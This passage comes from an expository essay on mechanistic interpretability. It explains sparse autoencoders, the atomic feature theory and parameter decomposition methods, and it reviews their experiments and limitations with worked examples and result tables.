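When a layer has more features than dimensions, no set of weights can read out one feature and completely cancel all the others, so small errors remain. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, the number of neurons needed to keep these errors small grows roughly as k² log m. For a fixed k, the number of features a layer can hold therefore grows exponentially with its number of neurons. The number of features active at once matters much more, since ten times as many require about a hundred times as many neurons. If the features are read with non-linear methods, only about ten times as many neurons are needed,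 according to older results in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

Several kinds of experiment support the hypothesis. Linear classifiers trained on activations can detect features such as the sentiment of a text or the state of a game, and researchers can change how a language model behaves by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this evidence supports a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are linear. They cite work showing that the strong version, that all features are linear, is false for some models.

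### How a sparse autoencoder works

To work out the arrows A and the strengths z(x) from the activations, researchers usually train a second, small network, the sparse autoencoder, and leave the network under study unchanged. Writing y for the activations f(x), a common version computes

scores = ReLU(W_enc(y − b)),

z = the k largest scores, with all others set to zero,

ŷ = W_dec·z + b.

The encoder W_enc has one row of weights for each entry in the dictionary. After subtracting a constant b, it scores how strongly the activations point in each row's direction. The ReLU removes negative scores, and the sparsity rule keeps only the k largest. Some autoencoders instead penalize the sum of the scores in the loss, but this tends to make the remaining scores too small. Each column of the decoder W_dec is one of the dictionary's learned directions. The decoder adds up the directions whose scores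 were kept, weighted by those scores, to produce the reconstruction ŷ. The loss is the squared distance between y and ŷ, averaged over many inputs, and gradient descent adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce it.

In a small example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses these same directions, with b = 0 and k = 1. The activations (1.2, 1.6) produce scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The sparsity rule keeps only the score of 2, so the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly right. Without the rule, it would have added all three directions, each multiplied by its score, and returned (2.4, 3.2), twice the correct answer. The activations (1.5, 0.2) produce scores of 1.5, 0.2 and 1.06, so the decoder returns (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.04. Gradient descent would then turn the first entry slightly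 upwards, and make similar adjustments over millions of examples.

To label a learned direction, a person or another AI model looks at the inputs that score highest on it and guesses what they have in common. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) describes a direction, learned from computer code, that is active just before the model outputs the word "class". A label chosen this way still needs testing on other inputs, including ones where the feature should be absent.

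A good reconstruction doesn't show that the dictionary is correct. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that dictionaries can reach zero loss without recovering interpretable features. Shi and colleagues make the related point that a dictionary with more entries than dimensions supplies candidate directions, which may or may not be the network's features. The case for real features therefore needs a reason why only one dictionary could fit the activations.

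### Why sparsity can leave only one answer

At first sight there should be many answers. Even if the investigator knew all the arrows, finding M strengths from d activations would mean solving for more unknowns than there are equations. Sparsity helps if the arrows satisfy a condition called restricted isometry. The version needed here is that, for some fixed γ greater than zero,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries,

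where the double bars stand for length. In plain words, no small group of arrows comes close to cancelling out. Suppose that two different lists of strengths, each with at most K non-zero entries, produced the same activations. Their difference would have at most 2K non-zero entries, and A would turn it into zero, which the condition rules out. So each set of activations has only one sparse explanation.

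The three arrows at 120 degrees from the first section satisfy the condition when K = 1, because a list that uses only two of them keeps at least about 0.71 of its length. They fail it when K = 2, because the three arrows add up to zero. In general, the condition requires at least 2K dimensions, however many features there are.

The investigator also has to find the arrows. When only one feature is active at a time, the activations of the three-arrow network lie on three spokes, so plotting them would show the arrows. When two features are active at a time, in a space with more dimensions, the activations for inputs with features 1 and 2 lie on a flat sheet containing the arrows a₁ and a₂. Those for inputs with features 1 and 3 lie on another sheet, and the two sheets cross along the line of a₁. Each arrow lies where its sheets meet, so the inputs must include enough different combinations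 of features, at enough different strengths, to show the sheets.

This method fails if two features always occur together. For example, if trees and sidewalks always appear together in the data, and their features always have the same strength, the activations contain only multiples of the sum a_tree + a_sidewalk. A single dictionary entry for "sidewalk-tree" then reproduces them perfectly. The method still fails if the strengths vary separately, because the activations fill the wedge between the two arrows, and any other pair of arrows that encloses the wedge can also rebuild every point in it with two entries at a time. Adding a few trees without sidewalks and sidewalks without trees would help, but more data of the same kind would not.

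### The atomic theory

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) turned these ideas into the most developed defence of the view so far. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, with sparse, non-negative strengths and arrows that satisfy restricted isometry. M is the size of the dictionary, and K is its description length, the largest number of entries any input needs.

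Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with any alternative that also reproduces every activation exactly and whose arrows satisfy the same condition. No alternative has a shorter description length. One with fewer entries must use at least 2K of them on some input, twice the most that the original uses on any input. One with the same size and description length is the same dictionary with its entries in a different order. Because the features can't be replaced by a set that gives a shorter description, Peng and colleagues call them atomic.

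They explain the result by comparing the dictionary to a vocabulary. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But describing a tree standing alone would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of one. This partly answers the question Reid left open of how an analyst can tell when to stop. An analysis into atoms is complete when any other vocabulary that describes everything as briefly would have to be larger.

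Peng and colleagues published a computer-checked version of the proof, so the proof is unlikely to be the weak point, but the assumptions are strong. The equation f(x) = A·z(x) must hold exactly. Every combination of K features must also occur, at strengths varied enough that no finite number of smaller sheets could contain them. With only 1,000 features and ten active at a time, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, and many would make no sense as a text. Taken literally, the condition requires infinitely many inputs, but a model with a maximum input length has a finite number. Such idealisations are common in mathematics, but this one means that the theorem can't show that any real network has atomic features. Peng and colleagues say this too, and add that a reader might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

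This view is in doubt because sparse autoencoders do not seem to find one fixed set of features. A broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and two dictionaries can differ even when only their random seeds do. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes conditions under which such dictionaries would nearly agree. Peng and colleagues argue that we should expect much of this variation if the atomic theory is true, because trained dictionaries are smaller than the true one and their training data contain some features more often than others.

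Their second theorem, the recovery principle, concerns a dictionary with room for only m of the M atoms. If its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size, it recovers the atoms that are most common in its training data. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, and T(m) the sum of these shares over all atoms outside the m most common. Recovery of atom i is guaranteed if

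pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C doesn't depend on m or M. A larger dictionary has a smaller T(m), so it recovers the same common atoms and then some rarer ones. The theorem assumes that the autoencoder uses the right K, that strengths are well spread out, and that no atom nearly always brings another with it.

This guarantee is an extremely weak guide to how many atoms a real dictionary will recover. Even if the constant C were small, doubling the number of guaranteed atoms would take four times as many dictionary entries in a typical case, where the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank. But in the proof, C depends very steeply on K. For K = 32, the smallest value in the experiments, C exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰, so the condition holds only if the dictionary has room for practically every atom that occurs. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose, and their simulations recovered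 many more atoms than it guarantees. For real networks, the theorem is better read as a reason to expect a certain pattern, which experiments can look for.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues looked for this pattern in two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Google's gemini-embedding-2 produces 3,072 numbers per text and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b produces 4,096. For each model, they trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 entries, on about 90 million texts. They allowed 32 active entries per text in the smallest dictionaries and 128 in the largest.

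If the theory is right, many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Features in the dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries 72.6 per cent of the time for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron. At least in the larger dictionaries, more common features persisted more often, as the recovery principle predicts.

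Two random directions in thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity close to zero, so chance doesn't explain these matches. But a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so matched features can still differ quite a lot. A dictionary size of 4,096 also gave the most favourable of the figures Peng and colleagues list when comparing sparsity settings. At size 512, 59.2 per cent of Gemini features and 50.6 per cent of Nemotron features persisted. At size 32,768, the figures were 48.5 and 38.9 per cent, although there were only two larger dictionaries left to match.

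Peng and colleagues put the atoms into their simulations themselves. In one set of simulations, with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions and eight active at a time, between 93.6 and 96.1 per cent of features persisted on average, counting only matches whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.8. In the real dictionaries of size 4,096, only 59.7 per cent (Gemini) and 66.4 per cent (Nemotron) persisted by the same kind of measure, even with a looser threshold of 0.7. The real autoencoders may have used the wrong sparsity or stopped at poor solutions, or atoms may account for only part of what these models represent.

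A second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on the full collection and on four parts of it, such as the datasets built from Wikipedia and those that were not. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched between any two dictionaries. They compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15 per cent of PCA directions matched, and the median was 1 per cent. So the overlap isn't simply due to the texts being alike, although some pairs shared texts. PCA is also an easy method to beat here, since it can't find more directions than there are dimensions.

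The same principle can explain a finding that Sharkey and colleagues report as a weakness of sparse autoencoders. Dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats did. Refusals are presumably rare in ordinary text, so a dictionary of limited size would leave them out even if the network had a definite feature for them. A feature's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

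The theory's third prediction is that when a broad feature splits into narrower ones, it may disappear as dictionaries grow but should return once a dictionary is large enough to hold both the broad feature and the narrow ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on the first letters of words, on countries and continents, and on the classification of living things. At every level, average recovery was best at the two largest dictionary sizes. The clearest case was a feature for words that begin with "a". For each size of Gemini dictionary, they chose the entry that best detected such words and measured how often it was active on words with particular first two letters.

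| Dictionary size | Active on "ab" words | Active on "ap" words | Active on "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues illustrate their explanation with pets. Suppose a text about a cat contains the atoms "pet" and "cat", and one about a dog contains "pet" and "dog". A dictionary with only one entry available for these atoms learns a blend of all three, which is active on both texts. With two entries, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no single entry is active on both. With three, it can learn each atom separately. Peng and colleagues call the blends molecules. They also found that the dip in the "a" feature disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 active entries, so an overly strict sparsity rule may be the main cause of splitting.

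However, the dictionary with "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog" has fewer entries than the three-atom dictionary and uses one entry per text instead of two. If "pet" and "cat" always came at the same strength, it would also be exact, and therefore better by the theory's own standard of economy. The theorem for hierarchies avoids this by assuming that the two strengths vary separately. Even then, it determines only which texts each feature is active on, because subtracting some of the "pet" arrow from the "cat" arrow and raising the strength of "pet" to compensate leaves the activations unchanged. The experiments do not measure how far the strengths of broad and narrow features vary separately in real language.

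Curved patterns are another challenge to the theory. Activations for the days of the year often lie roughly on a circle, which looks like one two-dimensional feature rather than a sum of separate directions. Peng and colleagues took twelve month-related features from their largest Gemini dictionary and found the same structure in the features' strengths alone. Separate features that tend to occur together can therefore produce a circle, but the test does not show that the network builds its circles this way. Shi and colleagues note that the interpretation remains contested.

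### When training provably finds the features

Even if only one dictionary is correct, gradient descent might not find it. Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that one way of training a sparse autoencoder finds it. Each unit starts in a random direction and has a fixed negative bias, so it responds to only a small share of inputs. At every step it moves towards the inputs it responds to, independently of the other units. A unit that starts slightly closer to one feature than to the rest moves further towards that feature. After a limited number of steps, with high probability, every feature has at least one unit pointing almost exactly along it.

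The proof assumes that the activations are an exact sum of a few features, whose directions are random and therefore nearly perpendicular. The features must be about equally common, and each must sometimes be strong. There must also be many more units than features, at least about n^1.5 for n features, or more than 30 million units for 100,000 features. When Chen and colleagues let the units influence one another in simulations, far fewer were enough, because the other units no longer move toward a feature that one unit has already explained. The improved method they applied to a language model adjusts the biases during training, but the theorem covers only a simplified version.

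The hardest condition to meet is probably the limit on how often features occur together. Among inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In simulations with 256 features, where this limit is one sixteenth, recovery collapsed as the share approached it. With a million features the limit would be one in a thousand, and far more than one in a thousand texts about Wimbledon mention tennis. Peng and colleagues extracted hierarchies of features from their dictionaries, and the largest Gemini hierarchy has 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower features. These hierarchies suggest that real features routinely break this condition.

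Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from similar premises. They found that simple autoencoders without biases generally fail to recover the true features in full unless the features are so sparse that hardly any two are active together. In that limit, the best dictionary is unique and correct. In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions in a two-dimensional layer. The layer stores (0.5, 0.2), and the autoencoder gives the strengths as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third appears inactive.

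Strengths of 1 and 0.8 on opposite arrows produce the same activations as strengths of 0.2 and 0, so a better autoencoder would not have helped here. This is a failure of restricted isometry, as when the three arrows cancel. If a network stored features in opposite pairs and often used both at once, we could not recover their strengths even with perfect access to the activations at that layer. The positive results therefore depend on how the network arranged its features as well as on the method of finding them.

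### From a matching direction to a feature in use

Most tests of recovery check whether a learned direction is close to a known one or reappears in another dictionary. Neither result shows that the network uses the direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that researchers routinely delete or alter components when they study whole circuits, but seldom do so feature by feature to check that a recovered feature is real. Peng and colleagues also tested only for matches. They used embeddings of whole texts, so they have not yet tested the theory on the intermediate activations that a language model uses to compute its next word.

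When researchers have tested whether a dictionary keeps the information a network needs, they have found large losses. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model's performance fell to that of one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Part of the loss was also systematic, since other researchers have found that they can predict much of the reconstruction error in such dictionaries from the activations themselves. An advocate of atomic features can fairly reply that the dictionaries are still too small or use the wrong sparsity, as long as larger ones keep reducing the losses.

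Suppose researchers do close that gap, and deleting each feature changes the network's behaviour as its label predicts. They would then know which features the network uses now and which direction each one occupies, though not yet how its weights compute them. They would still have no evidence about which of these features, if any, the network had before training. Features that different networks share are especially unlikely to reveal how a particular network started. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 features with closely matching patterns of activity in the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, for subjects as specific as mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. Two separately trained models probably share such features because people write about bearings and tariffs. The direction that "tariffs" occupies in each model may depend partly on its starting weights, but a dictionary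 records only the final direction.

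## The view that the components are to be found in the weights

A dictionary of features can show that a layer represents tariffs without showing how the network determined that a text was about tariffs. The weights determine that calculation, and the activations are only its results. Some researchers have therefore tried to decompose the weights rather than the activations. Goodfire, where several of them work, likens activations to a model's thoughts and says that reading the thoughts doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them.

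Another reason to look for a network's mechanisms in its weights is that gradient descent "etches" them there during training, according to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a mechanism as a part of the calculation that the network needs for some inputs but not for others. One of its examples is the knowledge that the sky is blue, to which neurons in several layers may contribute. If we write out all the network's weights as one long list, the part that belongs to this knowledge is another list of the same length, with zeros wherever the knowledge plays no part. Subtracting the second list from the first should remove the knowledge without changing the network's answers on other subjects.

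If training did add such components to the weights one at a time, finding them would give us a partial record of training, which a dictionary of features does not provide.

### What counts as a component

Parameter decomposition, as researchers call this approach, splits a network's weights into a sum of components. In its current form it has four requirements:

- The components add up to the original weights.
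- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Removing the unneeded ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

The simplest piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, where u and v are two lists of numbers. Applied to an input x, it gives

(uvᵀ)x = (v·x)u.

The piece measures how far x lies along v and outputs that multiple of u, so researchers call v its read direction and u its write direction.

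Suppose W is the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). One way to split it is

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, with u₁ = (3, 0), v₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (1, 2), v₂ = (0, 1).

On the input (1, 0), the first piece outputs (3, 0), the correct answer, and the second outputs zero. On (0, 1), only the second piece has a nonzero output. If the network only receives multiples of these two inputs, it needs only one piece for each input, so the split is good.

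But W is also the sum of a piece with u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 1) and a piece with u = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1). This split needs both pieces for the input (1, 0). If every input to the network is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1), however, this split needs only one piece for each input, while the first split needs two. The matrix is the same in both cases, so which split is better depends on the inputs as well as the weights, and parameter decomposition always uses a sample of inputs.

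The third requirement, about removing pieces in any combination, rules out a kind of cheating. Suppose we add to the first split a piece with u = (5, 5) and v = (1, 0), along with its negative. The sum is still W, and if we remove both new pieces, the output on the input (1, 0) is still (3, 0). If we remove only the first, the output becomes (−2, −5), so a decomposition that labels both pieces as unneeded on this input breaks the requirement.

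### The attribution-based version and its toy models

Braun and colleagues published the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each component has as many parameters as the whole network. For every input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the k components with the largest estimates, and runs the network on their sum alone. Training adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives the same output as the original and all the components add up to the original weights. A further penalty pushes each component towards low rank, so that it is a sum of few rank-one pieces.

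Braun and colleagues tested their method on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was the network from the first section that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one for each feature. When a single feature is active, the other four columns hardly matter, so the obvious mechanisms are five matrices that each contain one column of the original and zeros elsewhere. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition can't find all five, because they split a two-row matrix into at most two pieces. The new method did find them. Its columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11 per cent too short. In a larger version, with 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the columns were about 6 per cent too short.

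A second toy network had to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so every neuron had to contribute to the outputs for several inputs. The method recovered one component for each input, and did so again, though less cleanly, when the researchers divided the neurons between two layers. Some components also performed part of the computation for a second input.

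These successes took a lot of tuning because the method worked only for a narrow range of settings. The user also had to choose k, the number of components in use, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. The method relies on gradients, which give only a rough estimate of the effect of removing a component. A thousand components would take up a thousand times as much memory as the network.

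### The stochastic version

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) dealt with these problems. It replaced the network-sized components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, which take up far less memory and can be grouped into larger components afterwards. It also replaced the gradient estimates and the fixed k with a direct test of whether the network still works without a given piece.

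A small additional network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number m between g and 1, and the weight matrix becomes

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A piece with importance 1 always stays whole, and a piece with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. Training requires the output to stay the same whatever the random numbers are, and penalises high importances. In the 2×2 example, the two opposite pieces would soon break this requirement. If the random numbers were 0.3 for one and 0.8 for the other, the pieces would no longer cancel, and the output would be (0.5, −2.5) instead of (3, 0).

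The new version recovered the columns in both superposition networks with a similarity of 1.000 and almost exactly the right lengths. It also succeeded on a network that its predecessor had failed on, which has an extra matrix in the middle that passes on its two-dimensional input unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for twenty pieces in each case but found five for the five features and two for the extra matrix. Those two are needed on almost every input and only their sum matters, so they count as one component of rank two.

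The result for the network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons is harder to assess. Both versions divided the matrix that leads into the neurons into 100 components, one per input. The earlier version also divided the matrix that leads out of them into about 100 components, while the stochastic version produced a single component of rank 50. The stochastic version's developers concluded that the earlier answer was wrong, partly because theirs matched the original network's calculations more closely. But they also write that they were originally unsure which answer was true. The toy network did not provide an independent check for this matrix, because the researchers relied on the method to settle what the true mechanism was.

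The stochastic version also handled a three-layer network that the first version could not, though the results for the deeper networks varied with the random seed.

Christensen and Smith then adapted the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They trained a two-layer transformer to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copy whatever had followed it. To do this, the first layer has to mark each symbol with the one before it, and the second has to look up the mark. The decomposition recovered both steps, with a single piece in each of five matrices and eleven in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of the copied symbol. The decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's, but the attention pattern in its first layer was noticeably different, so a matching output didn't guarantee that the internal steps matched.

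Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing one or two of them in the first layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete and had little effect on the sentence about the other. The edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed the step from athlete to sport but not the step from sport to athlete.

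### The adversarial version and a small language model

Random tests can miss rare combinations of pieces that spoil the output when removed together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) added an adversarial optimiser that searches for the most damaging way to shrink or remove the supposedly unneeded pieces. The decomposition must learn to withstand it.

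They use an extreme case to explain why the test must be so strict. Someone could invent one component for each training text, chosen to give the right output on that text, and add one more to make them all sum to the original weights. Each text would need only one component, and the reconstruction would be perfect. But this would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works, and it fails the test as soon as the components for other texts are allowed to stay switched on.

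They also penalized how often each piece is needed. Without this penalty, a single rank-one piece could do two unrelated jobs, one when its reading was positive and another when it was negative.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this version to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. They decomposed the roughly 28 million weights outside the tables that convert words to numbers and back. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were used. The network needed an average of 205 of these 9,972, or about 2 per cent, at each position in a text.

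The table gives the network's loss when it runs on the pieces alone, without the small remainder they don't account for. The last column shows what share of its original training the network had completed when it had the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
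| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces together therefore account for most of what the network can do, but the few the method marks as needed perform only as well as a much less trained version of it. The last two figures are similar to the one for GPT-4 and its dictionary in the previous section. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed every layer instead of one, which is harder, but their model was far smaller.

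The network also fails the test of removing unneeded pieces in any combination. After 20 steps of searching, the adversary had changed the output moderately (a divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change). The divergence was 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320, so removing some combinations of "unneeded" pieces wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but not necessarily complete robustness, because an adversary with enough time can add up tiny amounts of interference from thousands of unneeded pieces. A decomposition that had to prevent this might have to call nearly everything important. This is reasonable, but it makes the requirement a matter of degree, and they say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

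The adversary does make a practical difference when researchers trace a single behaviour. The model gives a 55 per cent probability to a closing angle bracket after the text "< u , v". Without an adversary, Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that could predict the bracket with everything else switched off. Those 14 failed completely once an adversary could switch other pieces back on, so they were only part of the mechanism. They were still a real part of it, since deleting two of them from the original network cut the probability to 5 per cent.

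Some of the pieces also span several of the architecture's units. Researchers often look for "previous-token heads", attention heads that look back at the preceding word or word fragment. In this model, two pieces, one in the matrix that forms attention queries and one in the matrix that forms keys, produce much of this behaviour across several heads. The mechanisms a network learns in training therefore need not follow the architecture's division into heads.

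### Splitting and agreement between runs

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method, parameter decomposition, with transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders and learn to predict a layer's output from its input using many units, few of them active at once. With each method trained in its usual way, parameter decomposition gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers also trained the transcoders to match the network's final output, but the transcoders then worked only under the conditions in which they had been trained. Some raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when each received the original network's activations, but by about 3 when they received one another's output. Parameter decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition.

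The two methods differ more in how they split broad features. The number of transcoder units in use grew almost in step with the number available. Between the smallest and largest decompositions of the weights, the number of available pieces grew eightfold, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This is because the pieces must add up to the original weights and be removable in any combination, so extra narrow pieces would distort the output whenever they were switched on unnecessarily.

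The stochastic version once showed something like splitting when its penalty on importance was too high. According to the forum post that announced the new method, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the cause was a mathematical error that let importances become negative.

Bushnaq and colleagues also counted how many parts of a small decomposition had more than one counterpart in a large one. The figure was 57 per cent for one pair of transcoders and 2.7 per cent for their own pieces. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they counted two parts as counterparts only if the cosine similarity of their write directions was above 0.5, and even decompositions of the same size often fail to reach this level. They found this by running their method twice with different seeds, matching each piece from one run with the most similar piece from the other, and averaging the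 similarities.

| What they compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Write directions | 0.48 |
| Read directions | 0.52 |
| Whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 |
| Groups of pieces | 0.32 |
| Whole pieces, before any training | 0.01 |
| Transcoders for single layers, trained in the usual way | 0.81 |

The similarity of two rank-one pieces is the similarity of their write directions multiplied by that of their read directions, so two moderate matches give a poor overall match. The figures are far above chance, but a similarity of 0.28 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. Repeated runs therefore produce a stable number of pieces, but the pieces themselves differ. Transcoders were much more consistent than this between runs when trained in their usual way, though not when trained on the network's final output.

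Some of the disagreement between runs is harmless. A mechanism of rank two or more, like the extra matrix in the toy network, can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, so two runs can't be expected to produce the same pieces. Grouping the pieces should remove this difference, since their sum is the same. The groups agreed only slightly better than the pieces, but the researchers had not tuned the grouping carefully.

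Bushnaq and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions rather than one correct set of mechanisms. They present components that meet all the requirements as strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that one would first have to accept the philosophical claim that such mechanisms exist in networks that aren't toys. Researchers design the task for a toy network, so they can say in advance what its parts ought to be. There is no known answer to check against for a language model, so the evidence has to come from what happens when someone changes the components.

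### Editing the network by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues tried such a change on emoticons. They found a piece in the third layer that was active mainly on characters that begin an emoticon, such as a colon, and not on the same characters elsewhere. They replaced its write direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They also trained small add-on matrices to do the same thing. Matrices trained on 947 examples did so with fewer side effects than the hand edit, while those trained on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers say they picked an easy case, so the experiment shows that a piece can have the role its label describes, but not how often this is true.

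Vigouroux and Sharkey provided a better test in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (July 2026). They wanted to avoid decomposing a whole network when only some of its behaviour is of interest. Christensen and Smith had already done this by using only two sentences, but that leaves the pieces undetermined in any direction those sentences don't excite, so changing the pieces can have unpredictable effects on other text. The targeted version trains on two streams of data. On the target data, a few pieces must reproduce the output by themselves. On ordinary text, a catch-all component containing the rest of the weights stays switched on, and the pieces must interfere as little as possible.

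In the toy network with 100 inputs, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three of the inputs and recovered only the three corresponding pieces, in about a fifth of the training steps. In the four-layer language model, they extracted 1,638 pieces for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, using about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made only of these pieces behaved much like the original on CSS and failed on everything else they tried.

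They then moved to a twelve-layer model and two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Deleting the pieces specific to either line removed the model's ability to complete it, with almost no effect on other text. They also swapped the write directions of two pairs of pieces and adjusted their strengths. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its other output changed very little. These were the only two pairs they tried. The decomposition isn't trained to make such swaps work, so this is the best evidence so far that pieces can correspond to separate steps in a language model's calculation. However, the evidence comes from two short memorised phrases, which are probably among the easiest things to isolate.

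Two seeds also gave similar pieces for these phrases in the four-layer model, especially in their read directions. But the joint decomposition contained only 77 pieces, whereas the same two phrases activate 1,708 pieces of the full decomposition. When two pieces in a matrix are always active together at constant strengths on the target data, the method can merge them into one, so the number of pieces depends on the range of inputs the investigator chooses. The full decomposition has a similar limit. One of its developers wrote in the discussion under the forum post that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all in use at every position of every text.

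The method can also miss parts that the network uses. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number in two separate ways, either of which was enough. Because the method looks for the fewest pieces that reproduce the output, it left out many of the duplicates. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition.

### A challenge from larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, doubt that the adversarial version works on larger models. In September 2026 they applied it to single matrices from three language models. To test whether the pieces had coherent meanings, they gave an AI judge four text examples on which a piece was active and one taken from a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The judge was right 37 per cent of the time for GPT-2 small,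 but did only about as well as guessing for the two larger models, Gemma-2-2B (20 per cent) and Qwen-3-8B (22 per cent). Removing selected pieces was also no better than removing random ones at changing a chosen feature without disturbing others.

Cao and colleagues argue that a weight matrix can be decomposed in too many ways, and that the network's final output gives too little guidance about a matrix deep inside it. Their own method learns a dictionary of activation features together with a set of weight pieces, one for each feature, and requires the pieces to reproduce the matrix's immediate output. With this method, the judge's success rate rose to between 57 and 68 per cent. However, Cao and colleagues were testing a method that competes with their own, and decomposing one matrix is a different task from decomposing a whole network. When Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below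 0.1, the pieces from their own model did about as well on a similar test as transcoders trained in the usual way. Cao and colleagues tried the same threshold, but the scores for the larger models stayed near chance.

If this result holds up, researchers looking for components in the weights of large models will probably also need features of the activations, and the disputes about whether those features are real will carry over to the weights.

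### Components and the steps of learning

The idea that gradient descent etches mechanisms into the weights is true in one precise sense. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, and let δ list how steeply the loss rises with each number in y. A step of gradient descent on one example changes W by −ηδxᵀ, where η is the step size. This change is itself a rank-one piece. It reads along the input x and writes in the direction that lowers the loss. Writing W₀ for the starting matrix, and numbering the steps, the final matrix is

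W = W₀ − η(δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + δ₃x₃ᵀ + …).

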